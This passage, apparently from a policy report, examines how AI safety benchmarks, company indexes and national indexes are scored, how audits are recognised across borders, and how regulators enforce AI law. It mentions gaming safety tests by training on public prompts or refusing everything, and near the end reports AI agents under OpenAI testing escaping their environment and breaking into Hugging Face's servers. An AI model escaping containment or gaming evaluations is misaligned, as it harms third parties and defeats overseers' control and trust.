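Some of these choices are technical. Statisticians can check whether the panel marks consistently, whether two indicators count the same fault twice, and whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking. But they cannot determine how much unfairness a country should accept in return for safety. Equal weights don't avoid this question, because they assume the dimensions matter equally. Choosing the scale also requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide how bad a 10% failure rate is.

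### Grading AI systems

AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots by how often they give harmful responses. MLCommons uses more than 24,000 test prompts per language, covering 12 hazards that range from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. A set of other AI models judges whether each response breaks the rules. The score is the chatbot's rate of violating responses divided by the rate of a reference system:

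S* = S_chatbot / S_reference

A chatbot is "Very Good" if this ratio is at most 0.5, "Good" up to 1.5, "Fair" up to 3 and "Poor" above that. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute limit of 0.1% violating responses.

If a chatbot breaks the rules in 1.2% of its responses and the reference system does so in 2%, the ratio is 0.6 and the chatbot is graded Good. If MLCommons later chose a reference with a rate of 0.7%, the ratio would rise to 1.7 and the same chatbot would drop to Fair. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference for version 1.0 combined the two best-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. "Good" therefore meant about as safe as the best small open models of 2024, and anyone comparing grades from different years also needs the violation rates.

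An overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. If each hazard has the same number of prompts, a chatbot that helps with 12% of requests about weapons of mass destruction and never fails elsewhere fails on 1% of prompts overall. Against a reference that fails on 2.5% of prompts for every hazard, it would be graded Very Good overall but Poor on weapons. MLCommons publishes both overall and per-hazard grades, so a careful buyer could find the problem.

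Each grade applies to a particular configuration of a model. In the version 1.0 results, Mistral Large was graded Fair on its own and Good with a filter that checked its responses. A buyer who saw the better grade and bought the model without the filter would get a less safe product.

Version 1.4 of the AILuminate standard separates grading a response from deciding whether it is a violation, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Graders mark each response from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 for how much practical help it gives. A separate document sets out which marks count as a violation, and for most hazards a 2 on either scale is enough.

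Two countries could share the marks and apply different thresholds to them, but people agree less about the marks than about the verdict. When nine reviewers graded the same 40 responses, their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict and 0.54 and 0.63 for the two marks.

COMPL-AI is meant to measure how well language models meet the EU's AI Act. The research institutes ETH Zurich and INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI built it by translating the Act's broad requirements into technical ones and matching those to benchmarks. They first tested 12 models, all now old. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* reports that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus shared the highest overall score, 0.89 out of 1, and Gemma-2-9B had the lowest, 0.72. Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.32 for resistance to cyberattacks, but its overall score must have been at least 0.72, since Gemma came last.

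Developers can use COMPL-AI to find likely problems, but it can't replace a conformity assessment, and a score of 0.89 does not mean that a model meets 89% of the law. INSAIT acknowledges that copyright and privacy protection remain difficult to benchmark. The Act also places duties on providers, such as keeping technical documentation and reporting serious incidents, that no test of a model can check.

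### Grading companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies. For the July edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as governance and current harms. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew about, weighting the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

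Averaging the six domains equally gives the indicators unequal weights. Governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each governance indicator counts for 1/24 of the final score and each information-sharing indicator for 1/60.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Much of the publicity concerned the finding that no company did better than a C+, but this depends on rounding. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- 2.7, so the institute evidently rounds down. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic a B- and xAI, which scored 0.65, a D- (0.7) instead of an F. The institute gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text, and only the C is consistent with rounding down.

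Some parts of the ranking are more robust than others. Google DeepMind did better than Meta in all six domains, so no choice of domain weights could reverse their order. Z.ai, a Chinese company, finished above xAI overall, but xAI had the better grade for risk assessment, so a reader who cared mainly about risk assessment would rank xAI higher. Z.ai's lead over Alibaba Cloud was 0.01, which is too small to be meaningful with so few reviewers.

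Companies from different countries are harder to compare because they produce different kinds of evidence. American developers often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers follow government standards and sometimes prepare for laws still in draft. To reduce the bias this difference can cause, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. It let them decide how much credit to give, so two fair-minded reviewers could easily reach different decisions.

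### Grading countries

The Global Index on Responsible AI compares governments. The South African think tank that produces it released the second edition in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The index covers 135 countries and assesses AI policy, the work of civil society and the wider conditions for responsible AI. It groups its indicators under five headings linked to human rights, such as labour and skills.

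The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports an average score of about 35 out of 100. Norway came first with 74.66, while the United States scored 53.34 and China 43.58. One local expert collected the evidence in each country, so a strict expert could lower a country's score. The center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a network of more than 150 researchers who gathered and validated the evidence, which should have reduced this problem. The evidence stops at 30 September 2025, too early to include the Illinois audit law.

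Another index published the same month ranked the United States first and China second, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). Neither country is in the Global Index's top 15. Both rankings may be accurate, because they measure different things. The Global Index focuses on human rights, while the Chinese center's report also praises balanced growth and the sharing of AI's benefits. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indexes of AI development and adoption from indexes of governance and ethics, though a few cover both. Readers who see only "AI" in a headline may not notice which kind of index it refers to.

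A country's rank is also a poor guide to how its companies rank. France came fourth in the Global Index, but Mistral, a French company, came last in the AI Safety Index. The two highest-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are based in the United States, which scored well below France in the Global Index.

### Written policy and actual practice

These instruments mix evidence of what organisations have written down with evidence of what they do:

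| Instrument | Evidence of written policy | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | None | Responses to single, artificial prompts |
| COMPL-AI | Disclosure of training data | Results on technical benchmarks |
| AI Safety Index | Safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies, signed commitments | Tests carried out, benchmark results, reported incidents, treatment of staff who raise concerns |
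| Global Index on Responsible AI | Laws, strategies and guidelines | Oversight bodies, budgets, monitoring and other signs of implementation |

Evidence of policy and evidence of practice often conflict. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising Meta. In the Global Index, researchers found signs of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active policy. For children's rights, 55 countries had a policy and 27 showed signs of carrying it out.

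Even implementation does not guarantee a good result, since a government can fund an oversight body that never finds a faulty hiring tool. An index of practice should separate activity, such as the number of inspections, from outcomes, such as the number of applicants a tool wrongly rejected. Outcomes are much harder to measure, which may be why so many indexes count documents.

### Why people want a single score

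A single score is easy to understand. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons says AILuminate should produce grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". A small hospital can't test ten chatbots itself, but it could refuse to buy any with a grade below Good. MLCommons wants buyers to use its benchmarks this way.

Scores can also encourage companies to compete on safety. The Future of Life Institute (2026) hopes that comparable grades will put reputational pressure on them. There is little evidence of this effect so far. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but approaching deadlines under American and European laws gave it another reason to publish one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous,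 even though they knew the institute would grade them.

Buyers can easily misuse a company's grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. A buyer choosing a chatbot would do better to start with a test of that chatbot.

### What a single score hides

An overall score can rise while an important quality gets worse. Suppose B's developer retrains it, raising its safety score from 60 to 80 but lowering its ethics score from 80 to 62. Its average rises from 70 to 70.7, and a buyer who sees only the average would think little had changed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), recent studies found that training to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.

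Once a score affects sales, developers have a reason to train for the test. Half of AILuminate's prompts are public so that developers can practise, and the official test uses the private half. Training on the public prompts might reduce a model's violation rate to 0.5% on those prompts but leave it at 3% on the private ones. MLCommons also has a jailbreak benchmark, which tests whether people can trick a model into ignoring its rules. It withholds the details of the benchmark's AI judges because developers could otherwise tune their models to score well with them.

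Private prompts can still leak when a developer's own servers process them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a test that addresses this by running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a sealed computing environment. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and evaluated the responses. The prompts came from an AILuminate reserve that no model had processed. Using unseen prompts protects against memorised answers, but a developer could still train a model to do well on the kinds of question it expects.

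The simplest way to get a high safety score is to refuse everything. Maple and colleagues therefore want people to read safety scores alongside capability scores, since a system that does nothing is safe but useless. A model that learned to reject anything that looks like a trick, including harmless requests, would also appear more resistant to attack.

Companies can also raise their grades by signing commitments. Four companies in the AI Safety Index had no safety framework of their own, and some gained credit in that domain for signing general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Signing a commitment takes much less work than running a testing programme, so if an index rewards both, many companies will sign.

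Designers can fix many of these faults but will probably not foresee them all. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes how the makers of an early MLCommons benchmark listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on solving these problems for AILuminate, and in the following months people found many more problems.

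Missing data creates a different problem. Suppose a third chatbot scores 80 for safety and 70 for ethics, but its developer does not provide the documents needed to score compliance. The average is 50 if the auditors count the missing score as zero and 75 if they leave compliance out. The true average could be anything from 50 to 83.3, so nobody knows whether this chatbot is better than B.

Counting missing information as zero encourages disclosure, while ignoring it rewards companies for hiding bad results. But a zero makes it look as if the auditors found a failure, when they had no evidence either way. COMPL-AI lowered the scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus because their developers had not disclosed the training data, though the data may have been lawful. In the AI Safety Index, only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and answering it is itself one of the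 indicators. A company that doesn't answer therefore loses marks on that indicator and may lose more because the reviewers have less evidence.

Auditors should record why data are missing, because a developer that refuses to hand over its logs deserves a penalty, but one that obeys a law against collecting ethnic data does not. Publishing the third chatbot's score as a range from 50 to 83.3 would be fairer to its developer and more useful to the buyer than choosing one number.

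### A profile with minimum thresholds

The main alternative to a single score is to publish a profile, which gives a separate result for each dimension, and to set a minimum for each. A's profile would be 90, 50 and 60, which would show both its excellent safety and its poor ethics. Countries could use the same profile without agreeing on weights, and each could set its own minimums.

Minimums are still value judgements, and they create sharp boundaries. If the minimum is 55, a chatbot that scores 54.9 fails and one that scores 55.1 passes, although different testing teams' scores often differ by far more than that. More minimums also mean more false failures. If a sound product has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each test, and the errors are independent, it has a 14% chance of failing at least one of three tests (1 − 0.95³). With 12 tests, one for each AILuminate hazard, the chance is 46%.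 A regulator could reduce false failures by retesting products that narrowly fail, provided it published every result so that companies could not keep trying until they passed.

Different areas should have different minimum scores. Chatbot B passes with 70 for compliance, but it breaks six of the 20 legal requirements. High safety or fairness scores can't make up for that, so legal compliance should be left out of the average and have its own pass mark of 20 out of 20. By that standard, neither chatbot is ready for sale. Help with weapons of mass destruction also needs a strict limit, while a regulator can tolerate more failures in areas such as rude replies.

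Minimums give companies no reason to improve after passing, and they do not help a buyer choose between five products that all qualify. The buyer could compare those five by weighting their results. A bank might care most about privacy and a school about self-harm, so each should choose its own weights rather than rely on a published ranking. The profile's publisher can help by including the raw figures, the date, the product's configuration and the reasons for any gaps. If it also publishes a ranking, it should show how far each product moves under other reasonable weights. For A and B, this would show that either could come first.

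## Recognising audits made in another country

A regulator who receives a sound audit from abroad can still order a new one. If ten countries do this, the vendor of a hiring tool pays for ten audits of the same product. Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept one another's audits or certificates without repeating them. Ten countries would need 45 agreements to arrange this in pairs, so most working schemes have one agreement that every member signs.

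Countries can cooperate in four ways, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

1. Accept foreign test data. Country B takes the selection rates that an auditor measured in country A and reaches its own verdict. OECD countries have done this for chemicals since 1981. A safety test that follows the agreed methods in one country counts in the others, but each government decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.
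2. Accept foreign certificates. B also trusts the judgement of A's auditor that the tool meets the requirements.
3. Run one joint audit. A single auditor checks the tool against both countries' requirements and reports to both regulators, who must first agree on who may audit and how.
4. Create an international inspectorate. Both governments let an outside body send inspectors, and they pay for it.

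When country B accepts a certificate from country A, A's auditor may have checked the tool against B's rules, or B may have agreed to treat A's rules as good enough. The EU's AI Act allows for the first. The EU can sign agreements that let assessors in other countries do the work of notified bodies, but those assessors must apply the Act. The second is a much larger concession. A hiring tool that meets A's minimum impact ratio but not B's could enter B's market with a certificate from A, while B's own vendors would fail with the same score.

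### How a certificate crosses a border

A regulator in one country has probably never heard of a certifier in another. Accreditation agreements deal with this by having accreditation bodies from other countries assess the one that accredited the certifier. If that body passes, the agreement's other members treat its accreditations as equal to their own. Regional groups carry out most of these peer assessments, according to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which used to run the worldwide agreement for certifiers.

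APAC (2026), the group for Asia and the Pacific, sets out the procedure. A new applicant must have operated for at least three years and accredited at least two organisations in each field for which it wants recognition. A team from other accreditation bodies reads its documents, visits its offices and watches its staff assess certifiers or laboratories. A review panel examines the team's report, and a council of members decides. The team must return within four years. If the accreditation body falls short, the council can expel it or suspend it, normally for up to six months. An expelled body usually has to wait two years to reapply.

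The assessors work for other accreditation bodies, which the applicant's staff may later evaluate, so both sides have a reason to be lenient. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC) tries to avoid choosing a team leader from a body that the applicant's staff recently evaluated. But it keeps most evaluation reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell how strict the teams are.

Membership also does not oblige a government to accept foreign certificates. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, points out that certificates gain mutual recognition only if countries refer to the agreement in their laws or voluntary schemes refer to it in their contracts. If B's law on hiring tools doesn't mention the agreement, its regulator may ignore A's certificate.

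### The merger, and whether it covers AI

IAF and ILAC, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, each ran a worldwide agreement until the end of 2025. In 2019 they decided to merge, and on 1 January 2026 Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced them both. Global ACI had admitted its first members in 2025, including 156 accreditation bodies, according to ENAC, the Spanish accreditation body.

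IAF and ILAC have merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), but the transition is unfinished. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) reports that most former members had transferred by 14 April. In Germany, the economics ministry decides on joining, according to DAkkS. IAF and ILAC still exist as legal entities, mainly to protect their old marks, which certifiers can probably use until 2029. Certificates issued under the old agreements remain valid, so a regulator need not reject one because it carries an IAF mark.

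Global ACI recommends that laws require accreditation by a member of its agreement "for the relevant standard and scope". A country should include that phrase in its law, because without it a certifier accredited only for food safety might satisfy the law on AI.

Recognition covers AI management systems in Asia and the Pacific. APAC had endorsed ISO/IEC 42001 and the companion standard for its certifiers by September 2025 (APAC, 2025), and it names AI management systems among its recognised fields (APAC, 2026). Worldwide coverage is less clear. IAF's *GA Resolutions* record that the old agreement expanded in 2025 to cover anti-bribery systems, compliance systems and the carbon footprint of products, but they record no expansion to AI. Global ACI took over IAF's fields, so its list would include AI only if IAF or Global ACI added it separately.

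Without that addition, a certifier of AI management systems can still benefit from the general agreement on certifiers. IAF calls certificates under the general agreement "equally reliable" because the certifiers all meet the same standard. It reserves "equivalent" for certificates in a specific field that the agreement covers. A regulator who wants the stronger assurance should check the current list before writing Global ACI into a law on AI.

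Even in the Asia-Pacific agreement, an accreditation body can be recognised for AI before its peers have fully evaluated its AI work. A body that APAC already recognises for management systems can add AI by declaring that it meets the requirements. An APAC committee reviews the declaration, but a team fully evaluates the new work only at the next regular visit. A body that added AI a month after its last visit could wait almost four years before its peers watched it assess an AI certifier. APAC's 222 evaluators and technical experts together cover every field from aviation to medical testing, and probably few of them know much about AI.

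National programmes are growing quickly. Singapore began accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 in February 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. IAF (2025) reported that Canada accredited its first certifier while the standard for these certifiers was still a draft. Certificates from this early period may therefore rest on different national requirements. In Britain, UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* announces the end of a pilot and the start of routine assessments.

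The certifier BSI (2026) announced in March that it had obtained American, British and Dutch accreditation for the same AI standard. This suggests that recognition is incomplete, because one accreditation would have been enough if customers and regulators everywhere treated the three as equal. BSI may simply have wanted a familiar local mark for each market, but it still had to satisfy three accreditation bodies.

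### Four arrangements outside AI

Other fields have much longer experience with recognition. The Common Criteria arrangement covers security certificates for IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) lets a manufacturer satisfy several regulators with one audit. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise aviation, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluates how well they fight money laundering and terrorist financing.

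| Arrangement | Members | What they accept | Main exclusions | If a participant falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | About 30 countries, of which just over half issue certificates | Certificates for particular versions of products | Products that will protect classified information; most certificates based on deeper evaluation | Other members can stop recognising its new certificates |
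| MDSAP | Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US | One audit of a manufacturer's quality system | Approval of the device itself; inspections prompted by a suspected problem | The regulators can stop recognising an audit firm |
| ICAO | 193 countries | Pilots' licences and aircraft certificates that meet minimum standards | Military, customs and police aircraft | ICAO publishes serious concerns; other countries may restrict its airlines |
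| FATF | 40 members; more than 200 countries and territories in the wider network | Ratings of each country's laws and results, but no certificates | The compliance of any single bank | FATF lists it publicly; banks elsewhere check its transactions more closely |

Under Common Criteria, a laboratory tests a product and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Before other countries recognise a country's certificates, foreign experts shadow one of its certifications, and they are supposed to do so again about every five years. Members certify roughly 300 to 400 products a year.

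Until 2014, the Common Criteria members automatically recognised each other's evaluations up to the fourth of seven levels of depth. They now generally stop at the second, unless the product was tested against detailed requirements that the members wrote together. The change was meant to produce results that different laboratories could reproduce. Deeper evaluations depend more on the evaluator's judgement, so a foreign government has to take more on trust. Some European countries went further and recognised each other's deepest evaluations of products such as smart cards. AI regulators should likewise expect more countries to recognise simple tests than long audits inside a company.

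MDSAP avoids some of this difficulty because all five regulators supervise the same audit firms. The regulators examine each firm's head office and watch the firm carry out audits. Every firm follows the same list of tasks, which is based on the international quality standard for medical devices and each country's additional rules. The firm grades every fault from 1 to 5 and must warn the regulators within five days if it finds a fault of the most serious kind. Several thousand manufacturing sites take part.

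The five regulators still use the results differently. Canada requires the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices, while the United States accepts it in place of a routine inspection but can inspect a factory whenever it suspects a problem. This arrangement is close to a common core with national additions, and it was possible because the five countries already wanted similar things from a quality system.

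ICAO assesses governments instead of companies. Its auditors ask several hundred questions about a country's aviation laws, inspectors and handling of faults, and the country's score is the share of satisfactory answers. The world average is a little under 70%, although some countries score above 95%. Other countries need this information because, under the treaty that created ICAO, they must accept a foreign aircraft's certificate if the rules it was issued under meet the minimum standards.

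Countries can restrict foreign airlines in response to ICAO's findings, although ICAO itself cannot ground an aircraft. After an audit in January 2015 found serious faults in how Thailand certified its airlines, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand had to certify its airlines again, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017.

FATF sends assessors from other countries to judge a government against 40 recommendations, mostly about its laws and institutions, and 11 outcomes, which concern results. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put the recommendations in place, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that many still applied them poorly. A country that does badly may join the "grey list", which usually has around 20 names. Kida and Paetzold, two IMF economists, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country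 by an average of 7.6% of GDP. This threat clearly persuades governments to pass laws, but getting them to catch money launderers has been harder. A similar list for AI could easily lead governments to pass many new laws without producing many good audits.

### Four obstacles in AI

Trade secrets make it hard to show a foreign regulator why an auditor reached a verdict. Common Criteria members handle this by publishing a short report on each product and leaving the detailed evidence with the laboratory and the national certification body. Foreign governments accept the result without seeing every file because they have checked how that body works. The same approach could work for AI if the home regulator can see all the evidence. It would not work under the Illinois law as written, because the state normally receives only the redacted report, and foreign regulators would be relying on officials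 who had not seen the detailed evidence either.

National security is a greater problem for frontier models than for hiring tools. Common Criteria and ICAO leave out classified and military uses, and AI regulators could do the same for a hiring tool without losing much. But a frontier developer may sell the same model to banks and to an army, and the tests that matter most to other countries concern cyberattacks and biological weapons. A government may refuse to share those results because they reveal what the model can do, or how to make it do it. An agreement that excluded them would cover only the tests for less dangerous capabilities. Close allies might share the results privately, as some AI institutes already do with sensitive tests, but most countries would still receive only the audit's conclusion.

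Model updates can make a certificate obsolete before another country recognises it. Suppose a developer replaces its model every 90 days and a foreign regulator takes 60 days to accept an audit. Even if the audit is ready on release day, recognition is useful for only the model's last 30 days. Software certified under Common Criteria has the same problem. Each certificate applies to one version. The certifier can extend it to a new version after a minor change, but a major change requires a new evaluation.

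Regulators could reduce the delay by recognising the auditor and the method in advance, so that other countries accept each new result on the day it is issued. The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) works roughly this way, since regulators approve the audit firms first. Auditors could also audit the developer's procedure for handling changes, and that audit would stay useful for longer than a test of any one model. Countries would still have to agree on which changes invalidate a result.

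Rivalry between the United States and China rules out only some of the models for recognising foreign audits. China does not belong to Common Criteria or MDSAP, whose members accept one another's assessments of products or factories. Both countries belong to ICAO and FATF, which assess governments. Both also have accreditation bodies in the Asia-Pacific agreement, so they may recognise each other's certificates for AI management systems more readily than any finding about a frontier model.

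An AI version of the ICAO audit could assess whether a country has competent inspectors, whether they can demand documents from developers, and whether the government acts on their findings. No country would have to reveal how a model works. The results would not show whether a particular model was safe, but they would help other governments decide how much to trust that country's audits.

China and the United States may not agree to recognise each other's AI audits, mainly because they have less to gain than in aviation, where each wants its airlines to be able to land in the other country. The leading American AI developers mostly do not offer their models in China, so they would lose little if China rejected their audits. The two governments might still cooperate out of fear of an accident, but that would be closer to arms control than to a trade agreement.

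For hiring tools, all four obstacles look manageable. Vendors can disclose selection rates without revealing much, the military has little interest in the product, and countries that distrust each other need not recognise each other's audits. For frontier models, a few allies could realistically recognise each other's audits, but worldwide recognition of detailed audits is unrealistic, at least for now.

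### Recognition or a single set of rules

A single set of rules for every country would be simpler for companies, but governments would first have to settle their disagreements over values, then agree again every time the technology changed. Any mistake in the rules would apply everywhere, and no country would have tried an alternative.

Mutual recognition needs less agreement than a single framework. Two countries can start by accepting one kind of evidence from each other's audits, such as selection rates, and add others once they trust each other. Each keeps its own law and can withdraw if the partner's audits get worse. Faveri and colleagues use "regulatory interoperability" to mean deliberate overlap between countries' rules, for instance when several laws adopt the same standard. Recognition is much easier where that overlap already exists, so progress towards a single framework also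 helps it.

Even under a single rulebook, countries would still need to check foreign auditors, using peer assessment, shared test methods and occasional repeat audits. When three government institutes gave one model the same maths test, their first scores differed by several points, though no law had caused the difference. Since most of this work is necessary with or without common rules, it makes sense to start with it and debate common thresholds later.

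The strongest case against recognition is that it lets companies choose the laxest auditor. Suppose five countries each audit a hiring tool that ought to fail. Auditors in four would wrongly pass it 5% of the time, and those in the fifth 40% of the time. Without recognition, the vendor has a 5% chance of entering each of the strict countries. If all five accept one another's certificates, the vendor can apply in the lax country and have a 40% chance of entering all of them. If it can quietly try every country in turn, and the auditors' errors are independent, its chance rises to 51% (1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.6).

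Any notified body in the EU can approve a medical device for the whole European market. In 2012, reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same faults as one that its maker had withdrawn for poisoning patients with metal. They found a notified body willing to approve it. The EU then began sending joint teams from several countries to assess notified bodies, because national authorities had been too lenient with the bodies in their own countries.

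Recognition can spread honest mistakes too. Many countries relied on the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, European regulators, who had kept enough engineers to do so, carried out their own review before they let the aircraft fly again. A country that recognises foreign AI audits and then dismisses its own experts could not carry out such a review.

Several safeguards would make it harder to shop for an auditor:

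- A company has to declare every audit it has started in any member country, including those it abandoned or failed.
- Members keep a shared register of refusals as well as certificates.
- Teams from several countries assess each auditor, as in MDSAP.
- Importing countries repeat a random sample of foreign audits and publish how often they disagree.
- Any member can stop recognising a certificate at once if it has evidence of danger.

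The register of refusals may be the most useful of these measures for its cost. IAF had a public database of certificates, which it agreed to hand over to Global ACI, but readers can't tell from a list of successes whether a vendor failed twice before it passed. Companies would object that a refusal may be unfair or out of date. The register's operator could publish their replies and remove an entry after a successful appeal.

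Assigning auditors at random would more directly prevent vendors from choosing lenient ones, but countries would have to accept that a foreign auditor might judge their leading companies. Manufacturers in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) still choose their own audit firm. They can look for a lenient firm, but that doesn't let them avoid the stricter regulators, because every firm answers to all five in the program.

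### What the UN's scientific panel can do

The UN has the widest membership of any body working on AI. In August 2025 its General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, with no more than two of any nationality. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it may also write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses, set up working groups and consult outside experts. It presents its work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments and others, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

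The panel covers only non-military uses and may not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. It therefore can't accredit an auditor, inspect a developer or rule that one country's audits are equivalent to another's. The Global Dialogue can't do these things either. To create an international inspectorate, governments would need a new agreement that gave it powers and a budget.

The panel could help countries that are considering recognition by reviewing the research on how far testing teams agree, and reporting which methods give similar results in different languages and which do not. Small countries would gain most, because they can't afford to run such comparisons themselves. But the panel's task is to assess existing research, so it can't run its own experiments to fill the gaps, and it has no right to see evidence that developers keep private.

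Governments will also have to decide how far to trust the UN's AI panel. Oweke, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries in the UN's talks on AI, notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help choose the questions for the UN's climate panel and approve its summaries. This slows the climate panel down but gives governments a stake in the result. Governments have no such control over the AI panel, which reports every year, while the climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment. The AI panel also had to invent its own procedures, and its short briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke doubts that governments can fully protect the panel from the industry's influence, and the Chinese government would raise that objection if the panel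 recommended recognising American audits.

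## Enforcing the rules

An audit has an effect only if someone acts on its findings. If an auditor reports that a developer skipped its safety tests, a regulator, a court or a customer still has to make the company run them. In Gujarat, honest audit reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants that faced the greatest risk of penalties from the pollution board.

### The powers a regulator needs

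A regulator that receives a bad audit report needs the power to demand documents, test models, order fixes, halt a release and impose fines. It can't check whether the auditor was right without documents or tests, and companies can ignore its orders if it can't fine them or halt a release.

The EU's AI Office has had all five enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after providers' duties began. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) traces these powers to Articles 91 (documents), 92 (model evaluations), 93 (corrective orders) and 101 (fines) of the AI Act. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market. The office can also fine a provider for withholding documents or refusing access to a model, so a company can't avoid punishment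 just by hiding evidence.

National authorities in the EU have similar powers over high-risk systems such as hiring tools, but most of the duties they will enforce start only in December 2027. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for telling the Commission who their single point of contact would be. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly done so.

In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general enforces the state's frontier AI law. None of the three laws lets the state test a model or stop a release on its own authority. An attorney general can use general legal powers to subpoena documents, but has to persuade a court to order anything else.

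| Regulator | Demand documents | Test models | Order fixes or halt a release | Maximum fine for most breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU national authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, with lower limits for small firms |
| California | By subpoena | No | Through a court | $1 million per violation |
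| New York (from January 2027) | By subpoena | No | Through a court | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | By subpoena | No | Through a court | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York and Illinois laws also bar private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so a damning audit report may have no legal consequences if the attorney general has other priorities. In the EU, anyone can complain to the AI Office about a breach within its remit, but the office decides what to do.

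### What regulators have done so far

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He saw it at first hand because his firm represents such providers. The office now expects companies to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documents, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The office is only gathering evidence with these requests, so it is too early to say how strict it will be.

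California has gone further, but its main case relies on older laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attorney general still investigated, and his office announced a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

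The California Attorney General's office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

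No court has yet ruled on these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

The attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. These remedies could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. But he must first win in court, which could take years, whereas the AI Office can issue an order itself, which the company would then have to challenge.

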